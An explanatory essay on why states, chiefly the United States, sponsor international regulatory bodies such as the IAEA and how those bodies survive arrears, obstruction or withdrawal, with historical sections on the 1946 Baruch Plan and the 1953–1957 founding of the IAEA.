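# Why great powers sponsor international regulatory bodies, and how long these bodies last

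## What it means to sponsor an international regulator

An international regulatory body is an organisation that sets rules for states or firms, or checks whether they comply with them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world from Vienna, is probably the best-known example. Such a body usually has a sponsor, a state that proposes the organisation and supplies much of the money, expertise, technology or pressure that makes it work. The United States has been the leading sponsor since 1945, but *After Exit* (Heinkelmann-Wild, 2021) counts 115 US withdrawals from multilateral agreements or organisations up to 2020.

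Why would a state strong enough to act alone pay for a body that may constrain it? And what happens to the body when that state changes its mind? The American record on both questions runs from a failed 1946 plan for an atomic authority to the bodies governments have proposed for artificial intelligence since 2023.

*Why States Act through Formal International Organizations* (Abbott and Snidal, 1998) identifies centralisation and independence as the two key properties that help explain why states use such organisations. Centralisation means that one standing staff does work that governments would otherwise have to arrange among themselves, case by case. Independence means that the staff can act with some freedom from any single member, which is both useful and risky for a powerful state. A government that would never let American officials into its reactors may admit inspectors from an agency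 to which it belongs, partly because the United States cannot tell those inspectors what to find. For the same reason, the inspectors may report findings that the United States dislikes and cannot change.

### Regulators and their neighbours

The IAEA Statute, the treaty that created the agency in 1957, gives it both of a regulator's jobs and forbids its director general and staff to take instructions from any government. The agency may adopt safety standards, and it may run safeguards, the accounting, monitoring and inspection by which it checks that nuclear material does not go into weapons. But under the Statute, safeguards apply automatically only to material, equipment and help that the agency provides or supervises. They cover a state's own nuclear programme only if that state asks for them. Most states must now ask under a separate agreement, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

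Several other arrangements do related work, and people often speak of them as if they were regulators. In a discussion forum such as the G20, leaders agree on a statement, and each government then decides whether to carry it out. Vabulas and Snidal (2014), in *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)*, argue that states choose such informal bodies over formal ones when they want flexibility, speed, ambiguity or weaker enforcement. They also place these bodies on a spectrum of formality, so the difference between them and regulators is one of degree.

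A scientific panel reports on the state of knowledge and leaves rule-making to others. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change is the standard example. According to a University of Vienna account of current research on the panel, it is trying to be more "policy relevant" without being "prescriptive".

In a bilateral treaty, two states bind each other and usually check compliance themselves. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile sites without an international agency. Heinkelmann-Wild leaves such treaties out of his count because he defines a multilateral institution as a set of rules for at least three states. Excluding them makes sense in a study of survival, because when one of two parties leaves, no membership remains to carry on the treaty.

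A supplier club is harder to classify. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group agree on guidelines for which nuclear goods they will export and to whom, and each government applies the guidelines through its own export licences. The group makes rules of a sort, but it has no inspectors, its guidelines are not legally binding, and the states most affected are buyers that do not belong to it.

### What a sponsor supplies

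A sponsor first supplies the proposal, which takes little effort but settles a good deal, including whether to create a new body or use an existing one. In 1948 American officials needed a body to coordinate the Marshall Plan, the aid programme for rebuilding Europe. They could have used the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund or the UN's economic commission for Europe. Gray (2026) recounts in *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality* that they instead created the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation (OEEC) and gave it many of the functions that those bodies might have had. The OEEC was more a coordinator than a regulator, but every sponsor faces the same choice.

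States also fund regulators, mostly through assessed contributions, the dues that members owe under an agreed scale. The UN bills the United States for 22% of its regular budget and China for 20%. At the IAEA, the two countries together account for 45%, according to *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026), an opinion article in The Korea Times. A large bill does not make a state a sponsor, because the UN's formula is based on national income, population and debt. China's share is therefore weak evidence of its support for any particular programme.

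Sponsors also lend people and technology. Under the IAEA Statute, members may make nuclear material, services, equipment and facilities available to the agency. Technically advanced states get seats on the Board of Governors, the agency's executive body, in return. The outgoing Board designates the ten members most advanced in atomic technology for the next Board, while most of the other members have to win election. A state that leads the field can therefore expect a permanent role in running the regulator, which makes the regulator's constraints easier to accept.

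A dominant state can also offer inducements or make threats to bring other states into an institution and keep them to its rules. Heinkelmann-Wild adds that other governments look to the dominant state to judge what behaviour is appropriate, so its membership makes the institution seem legitimate.

The sponsor's last contribution is to accept the rules itself. A strong state may find this the hardest contribution to make, and it is easy to leave out. The IAEA Statute, for example, lets a member help run and pay for safeguards without requesting them at home.

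States mix these contributions freely. *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (Stricker, 2026) describes two non-proliferation agencies whose funding Washington has reportedly limited, even though the State Department credits them with directly advancing American security and economic interests. The branches of a government also don't always act together. In 1994 Congress capped the American share of UN peacekeeping costs at 25%, but the UN currently assesses the United States at 26.15%. The Congressional Research Service blames that gap for the build-up of peacekeeping debt, according to *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (Legis1, 2026). A president who wanted to pay in full would still need Congress to lift the cap.

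### From arrears to active opposition

Sponsors rarely withdraw all their support at once. The mildest step, nominally, is to fall into arrears by failing to pay dues on time or in full, but this can do damage quickly. In November 2026 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which verifies the destruction of chemical arms, lacked a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States, though still a member, had not paid its full dues for the year. Deutsch (2026) reported in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* that the organisation would pause operations in December and might have to stop destroying banned munitions in Syria.

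Arrears are also easy to reverse, at least in part. The United States paid the UN nothing in 2025, and by February 2026 it owed $2.196 billion to the regular budget and $1.8 billion for peacekeeping, according to Associated Press' *UN is waiting to see how much the US intends to pay* (2026). In August the administration told Congress that it planned to pay about $850 million, as ABC News reported in *US plans to pay $850 million of the $5 billion it owes* (2026). By 30 September the regular-budget debt had fallen to $1.31 billion. Peacekeeping debt had meanwhile grown to $2.95 billion, so the total was higher than in February. (Washington disputes the UN's figures and puts its debt well below them.)

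The formal penalty for arrears is mild. Under Article XIX of the IAEA Statute, a member loses its vote once it owes two years' dues, and the UN has a similar rule. Venezuela lost its General Assembly vote under the UN rule while owing $38 million. The United States owed more than fifty times as much and kept its vote, because the threshold depends on each member's own dues.

*UN needs to rebuild trust with major donors*, a report by Russia's state news agency TASS, quotes IAEA head Rafael Grossi as saying that he does not find the American decision to withhold or delay payments to the UN "illogical". He argued that a country that pays 22 to 25% of the bill may question the institution if it dislikes its direction, although he added that dues are an obligation. His argument suggests that sponsors use arrears as a bargaining tool, to change an institution rather than to end it. That may be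 right, but the OPCW's staff face the same shortage of cash in December whatever the sponsor's motive.

Obstruction goes further. The sponsor keeps its seat and uses its vote or veto to stop the body from working, for instance by blocking appointments. In a refusal to ratify, a government signs an agreement but never makes it binding on itself. Heinkelmann-Wild dates the American withdrawal of commitment from the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty to 1999, when the Senate rejected the treaty. In a suspension, the sponsor stops taking part but keeps the option of returning, as the United States did at the IAEA in 1982.

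Withdrawal legally ends a state's membership. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States out of 66 international organisations, nearly half of them at the UN. The Spokesman-Review's *U.N. secretary general says global body is at risk of fiscal collapse* quotes his reason, that they "undermine America's independence and waste taxpayer dollars on ineffective or hostile agendas". A state may still owe money after it leaves; one that quits the IAEA, for example, owes its dues for the year of its exit.

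Some sponsors go further than withdrawing and work against the body from outside. After the first Trump administration left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran and stopped funding the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, it pressured the states that stayed involved in each.

These steps run roughly from mild to severe, but states skip some and take others out of order, and a step's legal form is a poor guide to the harm it does. Heinkelmann-Wild's definition of withdrawal includes "soft" cases, in which the United States stays a member but fails to ratify or cuts its funding completely. It excludes obstruction and partial arrears like those at the OPCW, so a count based on it will miss some of the ways a sponsor can cripple a regulator.

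### Four tests of durability

Durability is how far a body keeps its members, activity, authority and compliance over time. Testing these four separately is more useful, because a body can pass one test and fail another.

The simplest test is legal existence, meaning that the treaty is in force and the organisation has not dissolved. Even this test is less reliable than it seems. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2020), in *Death of international organizations*, found that more than a third of the intergovernmental organisations created since 1815 have died, but Gray concludes from nearly a century of records that they very rarely die outright. The two studies cover different periods and may use different samples, and we learn little from either finding about the condition of the survivors.

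Telling whether an organisation still functions requires a test of its activity. *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray 2018) sorted international economic organisations this way and found that about 52% were alive, 10% were essentially dead, and nearly 38% were what Gray calls zombies, which endure without staying truly active. Her 2026 framework compares each organisation's meetings and outputs with its own past, and distinguishes life, stagnation, change and decline. She adds that a busy organisation may achieve little, and that a dormant one can be worth keeping because it preserves legal authority and institutional memory at low cost until governments want them again.

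Compliance means that states follow the rules. It is the most important test of a regulator and the hardest to measure. Heinkelmann-Wild lists compliance among his criteria, but he records only whether states pay their contributions to an organisation or publicly stand by an agreement. Those are reasonable proxies for commitment, though they would not detect a government that pays its dues and publicly supports a treaty while breaking its rules.

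The remaining test is whether a body can adapt when it loses its original purpose or its original sponsor's support. The OEEC did. Marshall Plan money ran down in the 1950s and talks on a European free trade area failed, but the members kept meeting. In 1961 they turned the organisation into the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), with new work in economic policy, data and country reviews. Much of the forum survived under a new name and charter. A strict test of legal existence would therefore count the OEEC as having ended, even though it was one of the more successful bodies of the period.

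The Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO), a seven-seat panel for appeals in trade disputes, is the reverse case. It is part of a larger organisation, but it does a regulator's job, since its rulings settle whether a state has broken the rules. It still exists in WTO law but has no members, because the United States has blocked every appointment for years, and it has been unable to function since December 2019. The United States complains that the body's judges created rights and obligations to which governments had never agreed, and has listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019.

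Compliance has suffered because a government that loses a case can appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no members, and so keep the ruling from becoming final. *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (Mail & Guardian, 2026) reports that the head of the WTO's legal division counts 25 of these "appeals into the void". One came from the United States, after a WTO panel ruled in September 2020 against the tariffs that the first Trump administration had placed on Chinese goods. Do Hyun-jung (2026) writes in the South Korean newspaper *Herald Business* that the United States appealed at once and kept the tariffs on the ground that no final ruling existed. The Biden administration also kept the tariffs.

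The Appellate Body cannot adapt either, because the WTO decides by consensus. In November 2026 Colombia, on behalf of 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time that the WTO start filling the body's empty seats, and the United States again refused, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

Any adaptation has taken place outside the body. By March 2026, 61 WTO members had joined a stopgap arrangement for sending appeals to arbitration, and it had resolved two appeals. EIN Presswire's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*, a repost of a WTO text, also records 22 new disputes in two years, five panel reports that members adopted without appeal, and eight disputes that the parties resolved themselves.

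## 1945 to 1949: the American plan for an atomic authority

In 1945 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, yet by November it had committed itself to seeking international control of them. In a joint declaration, President Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada gave three reasons: the bomb was more destructive than any earlier weapon, there was no adequate military defence against it, and no single nation could keep a monopoly on it. The third reason explains the hurry, because the United States could trade its monopoly only while it lasted. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) predicted that the American position would change profoundly within five to twenty years. Because the United States was reluctant to strike first, it might be worse placed than its rivals in a world of many atomic powers.

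In January 1946, the UN General Assembly set up an Atomic Energy Commission to work out a system of control. The Soviet Union had joined the United States and Britain in proposing it. The Acheson-Lilienthal report appeared that March. Five consultants prepared it for a State Department committee under Dean Acheson. They were led by David Lilienthal, who chaired the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government power corporation, and included Chester Barnard, a telephone executive, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos.

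### Why inspection would not be enough

The consultants began by trying to design an inspection system and unanimously concluded that inspection alone could not provide security. Their main difficulty was that peaceful and military work are much the same until a late stage. A reactor that produces power also produces plutonium, which can be used in a bomb. If states may run such reactors only for peaceful purposes, an inspector who finds one must still determine what its owner intends to do with the plutonium.

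Inspection would also be an enormous job. One estimate was that a single diffusion plant for making bomb-grade uranium would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as meters. Barnard and colleagues expected Americans to find such scrutiny as obnoxious as anyone else would. They doubted that able scientists would take this dreary police work, and without them the inspectors would fall behind the technology and miss any factory that used a principle they did not know. Each government would also suspect its rivals of cheating and so have a reason to cheat first.

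The plan would transfer all dangerous atomic work from states to an Atomic Development Authority. The Authority would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium, and run the mines, refineries, separation plants and reactors that made plutonium. Only the Authority could research atomic explosives. States and private firms could do the rest under licence, including medical research with radioactive tracers, small research reactors and some power generation.

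If only the Authority could mine uranium, inspectors would not have to prove that another mine was meant for weapons. Any such mine would be illegal, and its discovery would itself be a warning. The Authority's staff would also know the technology from running it. Geology made control easier too, since no chain reaction could start without uranium, and rich deposits seemed to occur only under special conditions.

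The boundary between dangerous and safe work was less solid. Much of the work classed as safe depended on "denatured" fuel, uranium or plutonium containing an additive that had to be removed before the material could explode. The idea drew enough questions that scientists from the Manhattan Project, the wartime bomb programme, met to re-examine it within two weeks of publication, according to the U.S. Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). Barnard and colleagues had not claimed that denaturing made diversion impossible, and estimated that a state that diverted the fuel of one licensed power reactor might need two or three years to make a few bombs.

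The Authority also could not defend its plants against the country in which they stood. The consultants wanted to spread plants and stockpiles among nations, so that if one government seized those on its soil, the others could use the ones on theirs. The plan therefore offered states a long warning, after which they would have to protect themselves.

### Baruch's punishments and the Soviet reply

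Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an elderly adviser to earlier presidents, to present the American proposal to the UN commission. In his speech on 14 June 1946, Baruch kept most of the consultants' design, but he asked for "managerial control or ownership" of dangerous activities, a looser requirement than ownership alone. He also made a major addition, which was punishment for violations. Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) lists his proposed offences, including possessing a bomb, separating bomb material, seizing one of the Authority's plants and interfering with its work. States would fix the penalties in advance, and no state could veto them.

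Any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto a decision on sanctions. Baruch argued that a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, and that this left no time for debate. But even without the veto, the Council's other members would have had to be ready for war to punish a great power that was building bombs. The UN commission's report that December noted that a grave violation might give rise to the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, which a state can use without the Council's permission. The clause removing the veto probably added little security, and it gave Moscow a strong legal argument against the whole plan.

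Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered on 19 June with a draft treaty that put a ban before international control. Its members would promise never to use, make or store atomic weapons. They would destroy all existing stocks within three months of the treaty's entry into force, and within six months they would pass laws with severe penalties for violators. In the record of the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948), Gromyko explains that control makes no sense until states have agreed on the ban it is supposed to protect.

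His position on enforcement was less clear. Papers Past's *Soviet's Proposal*, a contemporary press report, described him as believing that nations would punish violators within their own borders. By the end of July he was calling that a misinterpretation. He told a private meeting that the Security Council could impose sanctions, though he thought the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, according to Papers Past's *Atomic Energy*. He also insisted that the veto stay "in any circumstances", as Press' *Russian Views on Atomic Energy* (1946) reported, so Washington and Moscow could each have blocked any sanctions they opposed.

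Late in the year, the Soviet delegation accepted that inspectors could make day-to-day decisions by majority vote, but neither it nor Baruch changed position on sanctions. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* is therefore slightly unfair to the Soviets when it describes the talks as a debate in name only, in which neither side budged in six months.

On 30 December 1946 (some histories say the 31st), the commission voted 10-0, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, to approve a report that included the American ban on the veto. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, called it a triumph for the American plan. The Dutch delegate had suggested a separate vote on the veto clauses, to show how much the members agreed on otherwise, but did not press the idea. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. OSTI's *international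 control*, a US Energy Department history, considers the plan dead by early 1947. By June 1948 the United States itself was proposing, with the support of a majority of members, that the commission suspend its work.

### The problem of sequence

Both governments said they wanted a world without national atomic weapons, but they disagreed about the order of the steps, which mattered because the plan might collapse partway through. Barnard and colleagues left the exact timetable to negotiation, but they and Acheson's committee set out a rough progression from knowledge and raw materials to factories and finally to bombs. The last column below shows what each side would have held if the plan had failed at each stage.

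| Stage | The United States gives up | The Soviet Union gives up | If the plan collapses here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks at the UN | The theory needed to judge the plan | Nothing | Washington has all its bombs and plants. Moscow has some useful theory. |
| The Authority takes over raw materials | Most other scientific knowledge, and control of its ore | Control of its ore, and its right to keep foreign surveyors out | Washington still has its bombs and plants. Moscow has shown outsiders its territory and has no bomb. |
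| The Authority takes over production | Control of its plants, and its industrial know-how | Any plants of its own | The American plants are still on American soil. Moscow has whatever the Authority has built on Soviet soil. |
| The Authority takes over explosives | Its bombs, and the knowledge of how to build them | Any weapons work of its own | Plants are in rough balance. Washington has more people who have built a bomb. |

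The United States is ahead in every row until the last, as the consultants intended. One of their tests for any plan was whether a nation such as the United States would still be relatively secure if the plan failed, and they assured readers that the country would be in a favourable position throughout the transition. Acheson's committee added that the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs when the Authority opened. Under Baruch's proposal, the country would stop only once control was working and the punishments were in place.

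American officials could hardly have won support for the plan at home without such assurances, but these made it a bad deal for Moscow. The Soviet Union would have opened its territory and handed over its uranium while the American stockpile kept growing. It would also have had little say over when it began to benefit. Under the report of December 1946, the UN commission would decide when each stage was complete, and that commission had just sided with Washington by ten votes to none. Gromyko told the Security Council in February 1947 that the plan postponed the ban indefinitely and that some people meant to use continued bomb production to pressure other countries. The UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947) also records his charge that the plan tended to secure a monopoly for one country. He was right about the years before the plan was fully carried out, but he exaggerated,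 because the completed plan would have ended the monopoly.

The Soviet order shifted the risk to the United States, which would have had to destroy its bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect, while the Soviet Union had none to destroy. A detailed system of control could follow later. If the arrangement then failed, the United States would still have had its plants and experienced staff, so it could probably have rebuilt faster than anyone else could build. But without inspectors in the Soviet Union, American officials would have had no reliable way of knowing whether they needed to rebuild. They also saw the bomb as a counterweight to Soviet troops in Europe while American forces there were going home.

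Barnard and colleagues hoped that negotiators would find a schedule for trading concessions in small, simultaneous steps. However, the two sides were not exchanging the same kind of thing. The United States could hand over bombs one at a time and stop if it felt cheated, but a government can't take back what foreign geologists have learned about its mines and factories, or what it has disclosed about how to make plutonium. The early steps consisted largely of such disclosures, so each side would have had to make its irreversible concessions when it trusted the other least. The consultants wrote that the sequence might decide whether states accepted the plan but would not affect whether it worked. They treated it as a separate matter for diplomats, who never solved it.

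### Was the offer sincere?

Historians disagree about whether the United States made the offer sincerely. The best evidence that it did is the consultants' report, which the State Department published. According to the report, no nation would legally own atomic weapons, the material for them or the plants that make that material once the plan was fully in place, and the United States would lose nearly all its advantages. The government also had a selfish reason to be sincere, because it expected to lose its atomic monopoly anyway.

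The case against rests on events after March 1946. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, Truman refused any agreement that would eliminate American weapons without a guarantee that the Soviet Union could not build its own, and he trusted Baruch to defend American interests. Baruch then added the ban on the veto. Gromyko rejected it within days, but Baruch still pressed it to a vote six months later. A negotiator who badly wanted an agreement would have sought a compromise on the veto. In later UN debates, Soviet delegates also quoted the covering letter from Acheson's committee against the United States. Another delegate replied in one debate that they were quoting the letter out of context and that it introduced a technical study, not a plan.

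Truman's condition seems weak evidence of bad faith, since a guarantee against secret bombs was the whole purpose of international control. Baruch's handling of the veto is stronger evidence. Still, the United States seems to have sincerely wanted international control while protecting itself at each stage of the transition, and Moscow had to judge the offer by those stages.

A more generous offer might also have failed. Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, shows that Stalin and his foreign minister Molotov followed the negotiations closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. The Soviet crash programme to build a bomb continued throughout the negotiations.

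### What the monopoly could buy

Espionage had already weakened the American bargaining position. Knowledge, released in stages, was one of the few things Washington could offer in exchange for uranium and access. Acheson's committee estimated that the first release might save a well-equipped country as much as a year in a five-year bomb programme. But Moscow already had some of what Washington was offering, because in 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had given Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Stalin took a direct interest in such work. The Cold War International History Project (1994) published a report that his secret police chief, Lavrenti Beria, sent him in 1945 about an approach to the Danish physicist Niels Bohr.

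The coming Soviet bomb reduced their leverage further. Every year of talks brought Moscow closer to a weapon of its own, which would give it security without foreign managers in its mines. Barnard and colleagues had warned that as long as the plants stood only in America, other countries could rely on American good intentions or start secret programmes themselves. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, about three and a half years after their report.

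The United States supplied nearly everything a sponsor can give a regulator, including the design, the technology and a large majority of the votes. It had a motive to propose the Authority because its atomic monopoly would not last. But that monopoly also gave Moscow a reason to want its own bomb before agreeing to international control, and Washington could not force it to accept other terms without going to war. In 1953 American officials applied their own lessons from the plan, proposing a far more modest agency that left national weapons programmes alone. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) looks at the plan for lessons about AI.

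## 1953 to 1963: how the IAEA was founded

On 8 December 1953, in a speech to the UN General Assembly that became known as Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic energy agency. The governments with nuclear stocks, chiefly the American and Soviet ones, would each give it uranium and fissile material (material that can sustain a chain reaction). The agency would guard these donations and distribute them for peaceful uses such as generating electricity. Governments would give only what "elementary prudence" permitted, according to the text kept by the Nuclear Museum. Eisenhower also stressed that work could begin without the suspicion that any attempt at worldwide inspection would arouse.

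The agency's official history is Fischer's *History of the IAEA*. According to the IAEA's *Personal Reflections*, Fischer helped negotiate the statute and was the agency's director for external relations from 1957 to 1976. He therefore knew the people involved and had some reason to view the result favorably.

### What Washington wanted

The proposal began as a way to slow the arms race. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested what American officials took for a hydrogen bomb. A panel under Oppenheimer had already urged both powers to limit their arsenals so that neither had to fear a knockout blow. In September Eisenhower thought of having both countries move nuclear material from their stockpiles into a common pool. He sent questions to Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), who replied in a secret memo, *Atomic Energy Commission Memorandum to President Eisenhower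 on Soviet Thermonuclear Capabilities* (1953). The Eisenhower Presidential Library catalogues it as concerning a "proposal of nuclear sharing".

The United States had about 1,200 warheads in 1952 and the Soviet Union about 50, so equal donations would have taken a larger share of the Soviet stockpile. Eisenhower later recalled that he had wanted to draw on America's "then unequaled stockpile". But the pool could not have disarmed anyone by itself, because a government that donated some of its stock could make more. Three weeks after the speech, Bowie told State Department colleagues in *Memorandum by the Director of the Policy Planning Staff (Bowie)* (1953) that a complete plan must control the production, storage and use of atomic material, and must deal with secret production.

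There is plenty of evidence for a propaganda motive. Before anyone thought of the pool, officials were planning Operation Candor, a publicity campaign about the nuclear danger. Memos about it are in the files of the Psychological Strategy Board, which coordinated American psychological warfare. C.D. Jackson, Eisenhower's chief speechwriter, first drafted a speech that was so much about Soviet bombs and atomic ruin that it seemed essential to add some hope, which the pool provided. Within a week of the speech, Jackson had a chronology of reactions in the Soviet bloc among his papers. Eisenhower was open about wanting to change opinion. He told a press conference that people who heard the word "atomic" thought only of weapons and of two nations (American Presidency Project).

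The evidence for a commercial motive in 1953 is thinner. A 1946 law required the AEC to own all nuclear facilities and fissile material, which left industry little room. According to the *Official History of the USAEC*, an AEC official wanted to remind Eisenhower of this. Congress loosened the law in 1954, and the first foreign cooperation agreement under the new rules, with Turkey, followed in 1955. Jackson's papers contain a preliminary proposal for the agency from June 1954, filed under the name of the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association. That suggests companies were close to the planning, though not that they drove it. Much of the early business was in research reactors, which both superpowers offered to win friends. Senator John Pastore, worried more about influence than sales, warned that the United States would have lost the battle if the Soviet Union was the first to bring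 atomic energy to Asia's "power-starved nations".

Washington also wanted a say in other countries' nuclear programmes, and it could attach conditions to the reactors it supplied. This motive is clearest in 1956, when AEC officials seriously confronted the fact that promoting reactors abroad also spread the means of making bombs. John Hall, who ran the AEC's international division, asked whether the United States should abandon Atoms for Peace. He concluded that it should not, because withdrawal would embarrass Eisenhower and leave reactor exports to suppliers who cared less about preventing military use.

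American conduct in 1954 suggests which of these motives mattered most. When the Soviet Union rejected the proposal, the United States announced on 1 May that it would create the agency anyway. That November its UN ambassador, Henry Cabot Lodge, suggested that the agency might act as a clearing house for requests and not hold fissile material. A government that mainly wanted to shrink the Soviet stockpile would have had little reason to continue, so the United States was apparently motivated more by prestige and influence, with some prospect of trade.

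### From eight suppliers to 82 states

In a note of January 1954, Moscow made a good objection, that even peaceful reactors could produce material for bombs, so spreading them might intensify the arms race. Gerard Smith, an American official, later recalled telling Secretary of State John Foster Dulles that Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, understood the technology better than Dulles did. When the Soviets asked how Washington would stop the spread, the Americans could say only that "ways could be found". Moscow also insisted, as it had in 1946, that states renounce nuclear weapons first.

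The United States turned to countries that had something to supply. In early 1955 it began negotiating a statute with Britain, France, Canada, Australia, South Africa, Belgium and, later, Portugal. The last five were included because they produced uranium. The group intended to agree on a text and set up the agency before inviting other countries to join.

In July 1955 the Soviet Union reversed its position and agreed to join the talks. It also pledged 50 kilograms of uranium-235, the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. A few weeks later, some 1,500 delegates attended a UN conference in Geneva, which persuaded many governments that nuclear power was near. The Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, India and Brazil then joined the negotiating group, bringing it to twelve countries. Between February and April 1956 the group wrote most of the statute as it stands today.

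A conference of 82 states met in New York that September to finish the text. The twelve had also drafted the conference's rules, which required a two-thirds majority for any amendment and gave delegates eight working days to propose one. Unsurprisingly, the draft changed little. The conference adopted it on 23 October. Bechhoefer and Stein (1957), in *Atoms for Peace*, count 70 signatures on 26 October, the first day for signing. The statute took effect on 29 July 1957, after 26 states had ratified it.

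In *Negotiating the Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1959), Bechhoefer judged the success of the negotiations to be their most significant feature. That was a reasonable view after the failure of the 1946 negotiations, although the IAEA's negotiators had also asked for much less.

### Seats for the states with the technology

The statute concentrated power in the Board of Governors, whereas in most UN agencies the conference of all members has final authority. The Board would approve safeguards agreements, appoint inspectors and judge whether a state had broken the rules. The General Conference, in which every member has a vote, could send a budget back to the Board but could not change it.

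Board membership therefore mattered a good deal. The eight suppliers had proposed lasting seats for the five leading contributors and five more to be shared among eight named uranium producers. India offered a formula that named no countries and divided the world into eight regions. This formula produced a first Board of 23 members.

| Seats | How a state qualified | Members of the first Board |
|---|---|---|
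| 5 | Most advanced in atomic technology worldwide | Canada, France, Soviet Union, United Kingdom, United States |
| 5 | Most advanced in a region with no member among the top five | Australia, Brazil, India, Japan, South Africa |
| 2 | Producer of uranium, with pairs of states taking turns | Czechoslovakia, Portugal |
| 1 | Supplier of technical assistance | Sweden |
| 10 | Election by the General Conference for two years | Spread across the regions |

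The formula for allocating board seats was ingenious, and it also suited the states that negotiated it. Nine of the twelve could expect lasting seats, and the other three could expect to serve every other year.

The Soviet Union joined the negotiations late but did well. It won a lasting seat and a clause requiring the agency to report to the UN Security Council on questions within the Council's competence. Moscow could use its veto there, which Baruch had tried to prevent ten years earlier. The Soviet Union failed to make the agency directly responsible to the Council, to raise the majority needed for a budget to three quarters, or to have the People's Republic of China represent China, but none of these defeats affected its own reactors or weapons.

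The division between suppliers and recipients was often sharper than the one between the Americans and the Soviets. Using archives from several countries, Roehrlich found in *The Cold War, the developing world, and the creation of the IAEA* that the two superpowers at times understood each other strikingly well, while uranium producers and future recipients of aid formed rival blocs. Many developing countries warned against "atomic colonialism". They obtained a reference to the needs of "under-developed areas" and, through a Polish amendment, a mandate for training scientists. They had wanted the agency to answer to the General Assembly, where they had many votes, but had to settle for an annual report to it.

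### Help in exchange for inspection

Article II of the IAEA Statute gives the agency two objectives. It must seek to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity, and it must ensure, as far as it can, that its help is not used for any military purpose. The AEC's own historians later called promotion and control contradictory, because success in one tended to hurt the other. But promotion also gave most states a reason to accept control.

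The negotiators expected the exchange to work through "agency projects". A state would ask for a reactor or fuel, and the Board would examine whether the project was useful, feasible and safe. The state would then sign an agreement promising peaceful use and accepting safeguards. Inspectors would report any breach to the director general, who had to inform the Board. The Board could demand compliance and impose certain sanctions. It had to report a confirmed breach to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly.

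The inspection rights were strong on paper. Inspectors would have access "at all times to all places and data" and to anyone who worked with the safeguarded items. The agency could examine a plant's design, require records and reports, and approve the method of reprocessing, the chemical treatment that separates plutonium from used fuel. It could also require a state to deposit any plutonium that its reactors did not need. The United States had modelled these provisions on its own agreements with individual countries.

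India led the opposition. Its spokesman, the physicist Homi Bhabha, objected that the deposit rule would let "23 gentlemen in Vienna" dominate the states that took the agency's help. France and Switzerland worked out a compromise. Bhabha also opposed safeguards on natural uranium, because countries with their own uranium would escape them. He objected to extending safeguards to each later generation of material produced from what was supplied, because a country that accepted help at the start might never be free of inspection.

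The complaint was hard to answer on grounds of fairness, but safeguards that covered only the original fuel would have missed the plutonium that reactors made from it. India lost on both points. It did win a phrase that limited the agency's rights to those "relevant to the project or arrangement", which kept inspectors away from anything a state had built without help.

Thailand proposed a late amendment that would let a state request safeguards on any of its own nuclear activities. Fischer thinks the idea was obviously American. The more cynical delegates wondered why any government would make such a request, and the drafting committee did not include a way to recover the cost of these safeguards. The clause later became a legal basis for inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

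The financing plan also assumed a busy trade in nuclear supplies. Members would pay compulsory dues for salaries, meetings and most safeguards costs. States that received materials or equipment would pay for them under a scale of charges, and any profit would go into a general fund along with voluntary gifts. For 1958 the agency planned a regular budget of $3,465,000 and hoped for $250,000 in gifts to pay for fellowships. It never drew up the scale of charges, because it had almost nothing to sell. Technical assistance came to depend mainly on voluntary gifts for money.

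The United States did not have to give up any part of its weapons programme to found the IAEA. Inspections were a condition of receiving help, which the United States gave and did not need. The only automatic legal duty of membership was to pay dues. The American arsenal grew to 18,700 warheads by 1960. When experts met in 1958 to discuss how to verify a ban on nuclear tests, Western governments, above all the United States, insisted that the agency deal only with peaceful activities, although it seemed a natural choice to verify the ban. The National Security Archive's *We can't go on the way we are*, a study of a proposed halt to making fissile material, concludes that American and Soviet leaders of the period never let diplomacy override their military postures.

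That limit helps explain why the statute succeeded where the Baruch Plan had failed. Neither superpower had to disarm or open its territory before the other, so they did not have to agree on who would make concessions first. Inspections fell on states that wanted help with reactors, and each could decide whether the help was worth accepting them.

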